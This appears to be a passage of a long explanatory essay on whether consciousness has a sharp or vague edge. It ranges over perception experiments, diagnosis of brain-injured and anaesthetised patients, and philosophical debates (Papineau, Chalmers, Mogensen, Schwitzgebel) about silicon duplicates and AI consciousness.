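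Suppose an image has ten features, and you have an independent 50% chance of seeing each one. You will see between three and seven of them on 89% of trials. If your rating reflects how many you saw, most ratings will fall in the middle of the scale, even though each feature is either seen or unseen. So we can't tell from ratings of a whole image whether awareness of each feature is graded.

Kumar and Srinivasan think their results are hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. They showed people photographs for a tenth of a second, with a ring of letters over each one. People first said whether the ring contained an X or an N, which was easy when the other letters were all Os (low load) and harder when they were a mixture (high load). They then said whether the photograph showed an indoor or an outdoor scene, and rated how clearly they had seen it.

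The first experiment varied the contrast of the photographs, and the second added visual noise instead. The analyses included 25 and 37 people, respectively. Kumar and Srinivasan fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's average ratings and measured its rise, with larger values meaning a more gradual one. In the first experiment, the average value was 0.029 under high load and 0.018 under low load. In the second, it was 24.3 under high load and 13.0 under low load, on a different scale because the horizontal axis was noise instead of contrast. Perception of the scene therefore seemed more graded when people had less attention to spare.

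A shallower curve is weak evidence by itself. Even if people always either see a scene or miss it, their average rating will rise smoothly if the contrast they need varies from trial to trial, and more variation will make the curve shallower. Kumar and Srinivasan recognise this and say the experiments are not a decisive test. The individual ratings are more informative. Under high load, people chose "Brief glimpse" more often, particularly at intermediate contrasts in the first experiment. Switching between clear perception and none would not by itself produce more "Brief glimpse" ratings, unless people were using that answer to express doubt.

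Kumar and Srinivasan argue that partial awareness can't explain the effect, because people judged a single feature, the gist of the scene, under both loads. But the gist may depend on many smaller features, such as a patch of sky, the edge of a table or the overall layout. People also rated how clearly they saw *the scene*, not how clearly they grasped that it was indoors. High load might have made them miss more parts of the scene, with each part either seen or missed entirely.

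The paper's proposed mechanism is also in doubt. In the abstract, the evidence that high load suppresses noise is that people identified scenes in heavy noise more accurately under high load. But in the results, the fitted accuracy at the noisy end was about 57% under high load and 60% under low load. The finding that ratings rise more gradually under high load doesn't depend on this explanation.

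### From a report to an experience

Even if the late brain response to every faint sound were conclusively shown to be either high or low, it would still be unclear whether the *experience* of the sound was all-or-none. Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. Jimenez and colleagues point out that people can report an experience only if they have access to it. A gap in people's reports might therefore mean that access is all-or-none while experience is graded.

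In the first quarter of a second of the vowel experiment, the brain's response grew with the volume of the vowel and did not yet split into two clusters. Sergent and colleagues call this stage "preconscious" because it comes before the split. They also think it probably involves signals looping back within sensory areas, and according to recurrent processing theory, such loops can be enough for experience. A supporter of that theory could say that people already hear the vowel at this stage, some more faintly than others, and that the split determines only whether they can use what they hear.

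Asking more questions wouldn't settle this, because people can report only what they have access to. Someone who says they were thinking about lunch may also have faintly heard a vowel and not registered it. The two sides agree about the recording but not about which part of it corresponds to experience, so they need an independent reason to prefer one theory.

Showing that experience follows the early, graded response would also not settle whether consciousness has a sharp edge. That response fades smoothly into the brain's background activity as the vowel gets quieter. The quietest vowel that has any effect might produce an extremely faint experience, a borderline one, or none.

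### From one percept to a whole creature

The volunteers in these experiments were awake and conscious throughout, so the experiments concern only whether one more item enters an existing experience. Nicolacoudis notes that neuroscientists usually treat being awake as a background condition for particular experiences. The experiments require wakefulness, but it doesn't differ between the trials that researchers compare.

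Consciousness as a whole could begin gradually even if single percepts change suddenly. Ignition needs a network of brain areas that can excite one another strongly enough, and this network could develop gradually in a fetus or return gradually after an anaesthetic. If single percepts instead fade in gradually, a creature's first experience might still begin at an exact moment.

Identifying consciousness with a network's ability to ignite does not clearly give it a sharp edge. In simple equations of the kind that Klatzmann and colleagues used, a second stable level of activity can appear at one exact connection strength as the connections get stronger. That value would stand out from its neighbours, as defenders of a sharp line need, but it exists only in equations without noise. In a real brain just past the boundary, random fluctuations would soon knock activity out of the high state, which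 would last longer as the connections grew stronger. We would then have to decide how long the high state must last to count as ignition, and there is no obvious reason to choose 50 milliseconds rather than 49.

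## Patients, anaesthesia and levels of consciousness

Doctors who treat severe brain injuries have to judge whether a patient is conscious at all, not just whether an awake person noticed a faint sound. Many of these patients seem to be somewhere between conscious and unconscious, but doctors have misjudged some of them. If such mistakes explained every unclear case, these patients would give us no reason to believe in borderline consciousness.

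### Diagnosis at the bedside

Doctors base their diagnoses mainly on behaviour. A patient in a coma does not open her eyes, and nobody can wake her. In the vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness, she sometimes opens her eyes but shows only reflexes. In the minimally conscious state she does some things on purpose, though not reliably. Doctors call this state "plus" if she obeys commands or speaks intelligibly, and "minus" if she shows only other signs, such as following a moving object with her eyes. She has emerged from the minimally conscious state once she can use common objects properly or correctly answer simple questions about her situation.

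The criteria for diagnosing a patient as "minimally conscious" concern what the patient does, although the term suggests faint or borderline experience. A woman who can only follow a mirror with her eyes might have rich experiences she cannot express. Her doctors could be sure of the diagnosis and still know very little about how much she experiences.

The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has a maximum score of 23 points across six subscales: hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. *Diagnostic Developments in Differentiating Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome and the Minimally Conscious State* explains that the lowest scores on each subscale are for reflexes or no response, and higher scores are for behaviour that requires thought, such as using an object for its purpose.

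Without the scale, doctors often miss signs of awareness. *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* cites a study by Schnakers and colleagues of patients whose clinicians agreed they were in unresponsive wakefulness. When assessed with the scale, 41% of these patients were found to be minimally conscious.

### Patients who respond only some of the time

Minimally conscious patients may respond at one examination and not at the next. According to *Estimating the Minimal Number of Repeated Examinations for Random Responsiveness*, a single examination misses the diagnosis about 25% of the time, even with the Coma Recovery Scale. When researchers checked clinical consensus against one examination, the misdiagnosis rate for the minimally conscious state was 24.7%, compared with 38.2% when they checked it against repeated examinations.

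Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2015), in *Coma recovery scale-r*, analysed the scores of 19 patients over 13 weeks of rehabilitation. Both minimally conscious patients and those in unresponsive wakefulness scored higher in the morning than in the afternoon.

Suppose a patient shows a sign of awareness at half of her examinations, independently each time. One examination will miss it half the time, but five will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Repeating examinations also creates more chances for a false positive if doctors go by a patient's best performance. If a reflex passes for a purposeful movement in 5% of examinations, about 23% of patients who have only reflexes will get too favourable a diagnosis after five examinations. So when repeated examinations find more minimally conscious patients, some of the increase may come from new mistakes.

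Repeated examinations also test something slightly different, namely whether a patient can show awareness at some time during the week. As with delirium, a patient who doesn't respond on Monday but does on Tuesday may have changed in between, so Monday's examiner may not have made a mistake.

### Following commands without moving

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow, while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did. Doctors call this condition cognitive motor dissociation because the patient can carry out a mental task on command but shows no sign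 of it in her movements.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (New England Journal of Medicine), looked for the same ability in 353 adults with brain injuries. They combined data that six centres in several countries had collected between 2006 and 2023. Every patient had a Coma Recovery Scale examination and, within seven days of it, fMRI, EEG or both to test whether they could follow commands, such as imagining a game of tennis or opening and closing a hand. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain recordings.

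| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Responded to commands in fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, minus | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, plus | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The first two rows contain the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, of whom 60 (25%) did so in a brain recording. The 28 in the first row are the clearest candidates for misdiagnosis, because doctors take a coma or vegetative state to mean that a patient is unconscious. A positive result required a patient to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the task for minutes, which is strong evidence of consciousness in a human. The 32 in the second row had already shown signs of awareness, so doctors had missed their ability to follow commands but not necessarily their consciousness.

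A negative result is much less informative than a positive one. Of the 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, 69 showed no response in the recordings. Even among healthy volunteers, the response rate in the centres' earlier studies ranged from 70% to 100%. Suppose the recordings detect 38% of patients who can follow commands, as they did here, and never give a false positive. A doctor who starts at even odds should then still think, after a negative result, that there is a 38% chance the patient can follow commands.

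Agreement between fMRI and EEG results on which patients responded was also barely above chance. Bodien and colleagues measured it with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of only 0.02 to 0.04. They suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate between sessions, or that the methods measure different things. False positives could also lower agreement, and a patient who has both tests has two chances of getting one. Among patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 46% of those tested with both methods had a positive result, compared with 18% of those tested only with fMRI and 13% of those tested only with EEG.

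The 25% figure is not a reliable estimate for brain-injured patients in general, because the centres used different tasks, recruited patients in different ways, and found rates ranging from 2% to 45%. But the centres designed their analyses to avoid false positives. False positives could account for all 28 patients in the first row only if the recordings produced them in one in five unconscious patients, which seems unlikely.

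### A test that needs no cooperation

Someone who cannot hear or understand the instructions will fail any test of following commands, however conscious they are. The perturbational complexity index avoids this problem by measuring how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head stimulates a small area of the cortex, many times over.
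2. EEG electrodes record the activity that follows, and averaging over the pulses removes most of the unrelated activity.
3. For each place in the cortex and each moment, a computer records a 1 if there was a significant response and a 0 if there was not.
4. An algorithm like those that shrink computer files measures how far the resulting grid of 1s and 0s can be compressed. The harder it is to compress, the higher the index.

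If the activity stays near the coil, most of the grid is zeros, so the grid compresses well. It also compresses well if the whole cortex responds in unison, because the same pattern repeats everywhere. The index is high only when activity spreads widely and different areas respond differently. Early studies found widespread, complex responses in minimally conscious patients and simple, local ones in patients with unresponsive wakefulness.

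To set the cutoff, researchers asked people in a benchmark group about their experiences, either at the time or after waking them, and chose a value that separated those who reported experiences from those who reported none. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* then applied this cutoff to 24 new patients, using each patient's highest score from several stimulation sites. Of the 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above it, as did 4 of the 11 patients in unresponsive wakefulness. Because those four could not report their experiences, researchers could not tell whether they were conscious without being able to show it or the index was wrong about them.

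A cutoff like this cannot show whether consciousness itself has a sharp edge. Suppose every unconscious person in the benchmark group scored below 0.30 and every conscious person scored above 0.40. Any cutoff between those values would classify the whole group correctly. If one hospital chose 0.31 and another chose 0.39, they would disagree about a patient who scored 0.35. The benchmark data would not show which hospital was right, or whether there was a right answer. Adding such patients to the benchmark wouldn't help, because someone would first have to know whether they were conscious.

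The cutoff also gives a yes or no for every patient, just as a pass mark does for every student. It would do so even if half the patients were borderline cases.

### Answering under anaesthesia

Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so a patient who became conscious during an operation could not show it by moving. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist first inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. The patient can then still move that hand, and the anaesthetist asks them to squeeze.

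*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports a study of 260 patients at six sites. Just after doctors inserted a breathing tube, 12 patients (4.6%) responded to the command, and 5 of these squeezed again to signal pain. Earlier studies had suggested the rate might approach 37% after a painful stimulus. In a later study of young adults, Lennertz, Pryor and their colleagues found a rate of 11%, and according to the University of Sydney (2022), half of those who responded indicated pain.

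Lennertz and Pryor's study also included nonsense statements, to check whether patients were moving at random. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that many of the patients understood the command.

None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery in the 2017 study remembered anything from the operation. This doesn't show that they felt nothing, because anaesthetics can affect memory separately from wakefulness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes research in which the anaesthetic etomidate sedated ordinary mice and mice without one type of receptor similarly, but impaired memory only in the ordinary mice.

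Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, urges caution about these responses. Patients with an isolated forearm move when asked but rarely move on their own, even during surgery. Under similarly light anaesthesia, patients given no paralysing drug may flinch during surgery, but in two trials totalling 300 such patients, none responded to a command. Pandit suggests that partial paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the brain sends signals to move but doesn't receive the expected sensations of movement. If so, the isolated forearm technique partly causes the responses it detects, and its response rates may not apply to patients who aren't paralysed.

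A patient who squeezes once for "yes" and again for pain seems to have understood two different requests, even if she later remembers nothing. The simplest explanation is that she was conscious and the anaesthetist had assumed otherwise, though she could still have been a borderline case or have had no experience at all.

People who don't respond may also have experiences. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes interviews with volunteers about the time they had just spent unresponsive under an anaesthetic. Four of 11 people given propofol reported dreamlike experiences, as did 15 of 18 given dexmedetomidine and 5 of 11 given sevoflurane. Nobody reported being aware of their surroundings. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) distinguishes responding, being connected to one's surroundings, and having experiences.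 It notes that the complexity index stays close to its waking level under ketamine even when people stop responding.

### One scale or several dimensions

Since a person can have some of these abilities without the others, it is unclear what a single "level of consciousness" would measure. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argue that no single scale can rank people's states of consciousness, because these states differ along several dimensions, including what a person is conscious of and what the person can do with that information. Someone having a vivid dream, for example, experiences a great deal but is unaware of the room, while the surgical patient may experience little except a voice and pain.

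Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also reject the idea that one creature can be more conscious than another. According to Lopez (2024) in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, they argue that being conscious requires a subjective point of view, which nobody can have to a greater or lesser degree. Lopez compares this with an opposing argument that consciousness comes in degrees because it requires attention, which itself comes in degrees.

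The argument from attention doesn't work as it stands, because something can depend on a matter of degree without being one itself. Winning an election, for example, depends on a candidate's share of the vote but doesn't come in degrees. Lopez therefore looks for a closer connection between attention and consciousness. In some attentional-blink experiments, people gave higher visibility ratings when a longer delay left them more attention for the second target. But Lopez acknowledges that someone who reports a "slight impression" of a face might be having either a faint experience of the face or a full experience of a faint face.

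Lee accepts that experiences vary in countless ways but denies that this rules out degrees of consciousness. Health and athleticism also have several dimensions, yet one person can be healthier or more athletic than another. For Lee, one creature is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever makes a creature feel some way at all. If that is a global workspace, the degree of consciousness depends on the workspace itself, not on how much information it contains. Rich experience and a high degree of consciousness in Lee's sense need not go together, so the two sides are partly discussing different things.

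If consciousness has several dimensions, some comparisons can be indeterminate. Suppose we score the dreamer 8 for vividness and 2 for connection to the surroundings, and the surgical patient 3 and 6. If vividness has weight w and connection has weight 1 − w, the dreamer's total is 2 + 6w and the patient's is 6 − 3w. The dreamer's total is higher only if w is more than 4/9. If nothing determines the right weight, there may be no fact about which of them is more conscious. Both are still determinately conscious in this example, so a vague ranking does not imply a vague lower edge.

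Either view of levels is compatible with either kind of edge:

| | Sharp lower edge | Vague lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| **One scale** | Any amount above zero is enough, as with mass | The scale measures something like the size of a workspace, and no exact size marks the beginning of consciousness |
| **Several dimensions** | A creature either has experience or does not, and experiences differ in several ways | A creature that is low on several dimensions can be a borderline case |

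Hohwy holds that consciousness has several dimensions and a sharp edge. "You're always either conscious or not conscious," he told Medical Xpress (*Changing our understanding of consciousness*, 2016), adding that people then differ in how much they are conscious of. But the case for several dimensions doesn't require a sharp edge. Whether a settlement is a village may depend on its population, its buildings and its distance from the next town, and some settlements are borderline cases. A doctor could replace a single score with a detailed profile of each patient and still not know whether the boundary between unconscious and conscious is sharp.

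### What corrected diagnoses leave open

Some patients who seemed unconscious, or whose state seemed unclear, followed commands in a scanner, which shows that they were conscious all along. But these tests can only find patients who are clearly conscious, so the results don't show that better tests would eventually sort everyone else into conscious and unconscious.

Suppose 40 of 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands and the other 60 have no experience. If brain recordings detect 38% of those who can follow commands, they will find about 15 patients. Now suppose instead that 20 of the other 60 are borderline cases, too badly injured to keep up a mental task. The recordings will still find about 15 patients, all clearly conscious, and the 20 borderline patients will get the same negative result as the remaining 40, who have no experience.

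## Silicon systems and the reference of "conscious"

When a patient imagines playing tennis on request, her doctors infer that she is conscious partly because her brain is like the brains of people who can describe their experiences. They could not reason this way about a silicon machine that followed the same instruction. The philosopher David Papineau thinks there would be no fact about whether some machines are conscious, because the word "conscious" may not single out one property, rather than because consciousness comes in degrees.

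### Whale oil and the silicon duplicate

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau assumes that experiences are physical and asks how researchers could discover which physical property pain is. They have to look for a property that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. This rules out many candidates, such as brain activity that occurs only with stabbing pains, or activity that also occurs when people feel only heat.

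But more than one candidate will always remain. Let P be a physical process in human neurons that occurs exactly when people report pain. Let S be the pattern of causes and effects that P carries out, described without mentioning neurons. In humans P and S always occur together, so no study of humans can show which of them is pain.

A silicon duplicate is an imagined being with the same functional organisation as a human but with chips instead of neurons. Pricking its finger produces S without P, so the duplicate is in pain if pain is S but not if pain is P.

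Papineau thinks neither answer is right, and uses an example from Ned Block to explain why. Suppose an Inuit community has a word for whale oil, and someone introduces a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. The word applies to the new product if it stands for anything with the right look and use, but not if it stands for a substance with a certain chemistry or origin. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, so the word's earlier use doesn't settle which is correct. Similarly, people learned to apply "pain" and "conscious" to human experiences, in which P and S always occur together. Papineau concludes that not even God could tell whether the duplicate is in pain.

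This is kind indeterminacy, in which it is unsettled which of several properties a word refers to. With "bald", by contrast, it is unsettled where on a single scale the word stops applying. The duplicate determinately has S and determinately lacks P, so it isn't halfway along any scale. Schwitzgebel suggests that "water" may have the same kind of indeterminacy. Even if a chemist knew that a glass contained only molecules with a heavier form of hydrogen, it might be unsettled whether "water" applies to them.

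### Why no measurement would help

Pricking the duplicate and asking whether it hurts can't show whether pain is S or P, because the duplicate's functional organisation guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" in either case. The answer has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer's credence should not change. The same is true of a flinch. A scan would show that S is present and P is absent, which the observer already knew.

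Papineau thinks we can trust other people's reports of pain, because other people have both P and S and so are in pain whichever property pain is. But we could not trust the reports of someone whose pain mechanisms surgeons had replaced with silicon, since that person would say "yes" whichever property pain is. Papineau also imagines finding that men and women have different arrangements of neurons for pain that perform the same computation, in which case women could trust other women's reports of pain but not men's.

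This result may seem absurd, and someone could treat that as a reason to identify pain with the computation. Chin objects that Papineau considers only one way of choosing between P and S: finding a case where one is present without the other. Scientists also choose the hypothesis that explains the most. If S explained why pains differ in strength and location, and the chemistry of neurons explained nothing further, that would favour S. Papineau could answer that this gives people a reason to start using "pain" for S, but doesn't show that the word already referred to S.

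Papineau accepts that some facts may be beyond our reach, so the failure of measurement does not by itself show that there is no fact. He therefore adds an argument from his theory of reference, on which our concept of pain refers to whatever it has the function of tracking. It tracks human pains, and because P and S sort humans in exactly the same way, nothing makes the concept track one rather than the other.

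### Replies to Papineau

In *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), Antony concludes that this argument fails. As Chin reports, Antony points out that theories of reference like Papineau's are notorious for giving concepts too many possible referents. If they do this for concepts in general, the fault may lie with the theories. Chin adds that a word can refer to just one of two properties even if both sort normal humans in the same way. If all and only people of above-average height had thigh bones of above-average length, "tall" would still refer to height. Papineau could reply that speakers would correct anyone who confused height with the length of a bone, whereas nothing they do separates P from S.

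In *Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity* (2004), José Luis Bermúdez argues that Papineau's position is inconsistent. Papineau says that pain is identical to some physical property, but also that there is no physical property to which "pain" determinately refers. Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, shows how both claims could be true. If a multinational buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere, it may be unsettled whether the new beer is Jones's beer, because nobody ever settled whether Jones's beer has to be made in a particular way. Still, on every acceptable way of making "Jones's beer" precise, the phrase refers to some property. A supervaluationist can therefore say that it refers to a property, although there is no particular property to which it determinately refers. This makes Papineau's view consistent but doesn't show that it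 is correct.

Many people will feel that there must be a further fact about whether the duplicate is *really* conscious. Papineau thinks this feeling comes from a habit of thinking like a dualist. If someone knew the new oil's chemistry, origin, appearance and use, and still asked whether it was really whale oil, they would be imagining an extra property that doesn't exist. But dualists believe experience does have an extra property, so this reply won't persuade them.

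Papineau also says that there is a definite fact about how the duplicate feels. This makes sense for pain, because the duplicate might definitely feel something that is not clearly similar enough to human pain to count as pain. It is harder to accept for consciousness as a whole, since anything that definitely feels some way is definitely conscious. Papineau instead talks about "modes of being", which even slugs, plants and stones have, and doubts that the phrase "something it is like" divides them sharply. That avoids a contradiction, but it leaves unclear what is definite about the duplicate apart from its physical and functional properties.

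Schwitzgebel sees little room for kind indeterminacy because he takes "conscious" to refer to the obvious property that a pinch, a visual sensation and a passing thought have in common. We may not know whether that property is physical or functional, but the word still refers to only one property. Papineau would answer that all these examples are human, so the obvious property they share could be either P or S. They therefore disagree about whether attending to our own experience is enough to pick out a single property.

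Schwitzgebel adds that even if Papineau is right, consciousness will still have ordinary borderline cases as long as each candidate property has them. For example, if the candidates are having a large enough workspace (S) and having a large enough workspace made of neurons (P), then a snail whose workspace is a borderline case of "large enough" is a borderline case of both.

| System | Has S? | Has P? | Is it conscious? |
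|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silicon duplicate of a human | Yes | No | Yes if the word refers to S, no if it refers to P |
| Snail | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline on both meanings |
| Silicon duplicate of a snail | Borderline | No | Borderline if the word refers to S, no if it refers to P |

Chin proposes that scientists could settle the matter by choosing a definition, as biologists do when they define "species" differently for different purposes. One laboratory could use "conscious" for S and another for P, and they could classify the duplicate differently without contradicting each other. Block objects that people would then ask whether what the first laboratory calls consciousness feels the same as ours. Papineau thinks that question assumes the same extra property, which he denies exists.

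### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues that functional organisation fully determines experience. If his argument works, the silicon duplicate is conscious and its material doesn't matter. Mogensen presents the fading qualia argument using Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game, and Robot, his silicon duplicate.

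1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. A series of small changes leads from Dave to Robot. Each one replaces a neuron with a chip that does the same job, so the person's functional organisation and behaviour stay the same.
3. Dave is conscious and Robot is not, so at some point in the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
4. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because replacing one neuron would not turn a vivid experience into none.
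5. It doesn't fade. If it did, someone halfway along the series, called Joe, would see pale pink and murky brown uniforms while reporting and believing that they were bright red and yellow. A rational being whose mind was working normally would be badly wrong about its own experience.
6. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

The series looks like the row of animals in the sorites paradox, but Chalmers doesn't assume that a single replacement can never end an experience. Perhaps it could end a very faint one. The argument also concerns what the laws of nature allow, so it is compatible with zombies being conceivable.

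Block disputes step 5, because Joe's mind does not seem to be working normally if he is so wrong about what he experiences. Chalmers replies that Joe functions exactly as well as Dave. Block thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that only functional organisation matters to whether something has gone wrong. There are also real people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Mogensen still finds Joe's supposed mistake bizarre, so looks for an answer to Chalmers on which Joe does not make it.

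### A borderline stretch in the series

Mogensen rejects step 3, which leaves out the possibility of borderline experience. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of brain activity. The term "brain activity" is vague, because there is no exact share of the active material that has to be neurons. As the chips accumulate, the pattern stays the same but becomes less clearly brain activity. Halfway through, it is borderline whether Joe has the same vivid experience as Dave, and determinate that he has no other experience, so it is borderline whether he has any experience at all. By the end, he determinately has none.

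Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is borderline whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, there is never a dim experience of the basketball game.

Joe still says he is having a vivid experience. But Chalmers relies on the principle that *conscious* beings are generally right about their experiences, and Joe is not determinately conscious, so he is not a clear exception.

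This answer faces a problem if surgeons start by replacing only the neurons that process vision. We might expect Joe to lose his visual experience, keep hearing the crowd and insist that he can still see. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes neural holism, the view that parts of the brain's activity are conscious only as parts of a single pattern that spans the brain. Joe's auditory neurons then can't produce the experience of the crowd by themselves. He has all of Dave's experience if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none otherwise.

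Holism doesn't imply that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex lose all experience. The overall pattern in their brains no longer carries visual information, while the pattern in Joe's still does, with the help of the chips.

Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. Some critics of holism think that local activity in visual areas can produce visual experience by itself. Mogensen points out that such activity might not be available for introspection, so these critics should expect people to be wrong about their experiences sometimes. The possibility of such errors weakens step 5. There may be other grounds for rejecting holism that don't have this consequence.

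This gives people who already think silicon can't support experience a consistent account of the series, but it doesn't show that they are right. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen says that we should therefore be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. How much less confident someone should be depends on how much their confidence rested on Chalmers's argument.

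### The same series with a sharp edge

Someone who thinks consciousness is sharp can't say that part of the series is borderline. They could accept that Robot is conscious, and then the series never crosses the edge of consciousness. If they think Robot isn't conscious, they have to say that, whatever order surgeons replace the neurons in, there is one exact replacement at which experience ends. Experience could fade before that replacement, which would make Joe wrong about his own experience, or it could stay vivid until then.

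| View | Dave | Joe | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional organisation is enough | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Biology is necessary, with a sharp edge | Conscious | Conscious or not, depending on where the edge is | Not conscious |
| Biology is necessary, with a vague edge | Conscious | Borderline | Not conscious |
| Papineau's kind indeterminacy | Conscious | Unsettled | Unsettled |

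Mogensen offers some help to epistemicists, who think there is an exact but unknowable point at which the activity stops being brain activity. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes are just as bright as long as the sentence remains. Similarly, the activity that carries an experience might degrade while the experience stays vivid, until too little activity is left to carry any experience.

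This makes a sudden end less mysterious. But the exact point where pencil marks stop being a sentence is hardly a break in nature, so the comparison doesn't support the view that the edge of consciousness is one.

Sebastián and Martínez, whose proposal Mogensen discusses, try to explain a sudden end with an equation for the vividness of experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a suitable scale. When L is 0, vividness can stay steady at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the steady level falls to about 0.71. Below −0.25, the only steady level is 0, so a tiny further loss of active neurons makes vividness collapse to 0.

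Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think experience obeys this equation. Under the equation, vividness also passes through every value on its way down and approaches 0 without reaching it, so there would be no last moment of experience. If L counts only biological neurons, Joe's experience would also dim slightly before the collapse while his reports stayed the same.

### Partial workspaces in machines

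No existing AI system duplicates a human's functional organisation, though a language model may share some of it under a more abstract description. Papineau notes that we can describe humans at many levels, from physics to computation, so there are many versions of S, and more machines are likely to have the more abstract ones.

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel considers what would follow if global workspace theory were true. On the standard version, the sound of a distant car horn either ignites and becomes available to memory, planning and speech, or never enters the workspace. But engineers could build a robot that sends information about walking to one set of subsystems and information about speech to another, with few connections between them. A signal that reached only some of the subsystems could be a half-ignition,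 and the robot could be a borderline case of having a workspace. Schwitzgebel observes that in basketball it is rarely unclear whether the ball went through the hoop. The human brain may similarly produce few unclear cases, but other designs might make them common.

*When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) describes a system with seven subsystems in two clusters, one of three and one of four. Some information reaches all seven subsystems, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches one subsystem in each cluster. The system might be a single conscious subject with imperfect communication, or two subjects that share some information. Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that there must always be a bright line between one subject and two.

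An engineer could in principle record where every signal in such a machine goes. If the engineer were also certain that global workspace theory is true, the only open question would be how global a workspace has to be, and more recordings would not answer it. This makes half-ignitions better examples for the structural reading than snails, whose nervous systems we know less well. But they are examples only if consciousness depends on a workspace, and integrated information theory would give an exact answer for the same machine. Schwitzgebel's argument also concerns what engineers could build, and doesn't show that any existing system has half-ignitions.

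### What a probability of consciousness expresses

The statistical models of Shiller and colleagues and of Chandaria and colleagues use checklists of indicators to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. Both models treat consciousness as either present or absent, so their results can't show that a system is half-ignited or that the meaning of "conscious" leaves its case unsettled.

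Sometimes such a number reflects plain ignorance. Suppose everyone agrees that having a workspace is what makes a system conscious, but a company won't reveal whether its system has one. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that it does should also think there is a 30% chance that the system is conscious. Inspecting the code would move that number close to 0% or 100%.

Now suppose the code is public, and the system plainly has a workspace like a human's. Someone might put 30% on theories that require only the right organisation and 70% on theories that also require living neurons. The result is again 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 30%, but neither group of theories supports that number, and further study of the machine won't change it. Butlin and colleagues (2023), whom Mogensen quotes, avoid this averaging by keeping the choice of theory separate from the facts about machines. They conclude that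 conscious AI could realistically arrive soon *if* the right organisation is enough.

The second 30% also expresses ignorance if Papineau is wrong and "conscious" refers to one property, as Schwitzgebel thinks. There is then a fact about which theories are correct, and the number reflects uncertainty about it. If Papineau is right, the theories describe different properties that the word could equally well refer to, and there is no such fact to be uncertain about, just as there is no fact about whether the petroleum product is really whale oil.

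Someone could also be unsure whether there is a fact at all. Suppose they put 30% on the machine being determinately conscious, 50% on its being determinately not conscious, and 20% on neither. A questionnaire that asks only for "the probability that it is conscious" gives them no way to report the 20%. They could answer 30% by counting only the first case, 50% by adding the 20%, or 37.5% (0.3/0.8) by excluding "neither" and rescaling. A reader who sees only one of these answers can't recover the three original probabilities.

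Asking for a separate probability under each theory helps show where the uncertainty comes from. If the answers are all close to 0 or 1, an intermediate average mostly reflects disagreement between theories. In Shiller and colleagues' analysis of chickens, no single perspective gave a median close to 0 or 1, so there was also considerable uncertainty within perspectives. More evidence about chickens might remove some of that uncertainty. But if someone had recorded every signal in a half-ignited machine and still gave 50% under global workspace theory alone, no further evidence about the machine would change the number.

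## What the difference means for moral status

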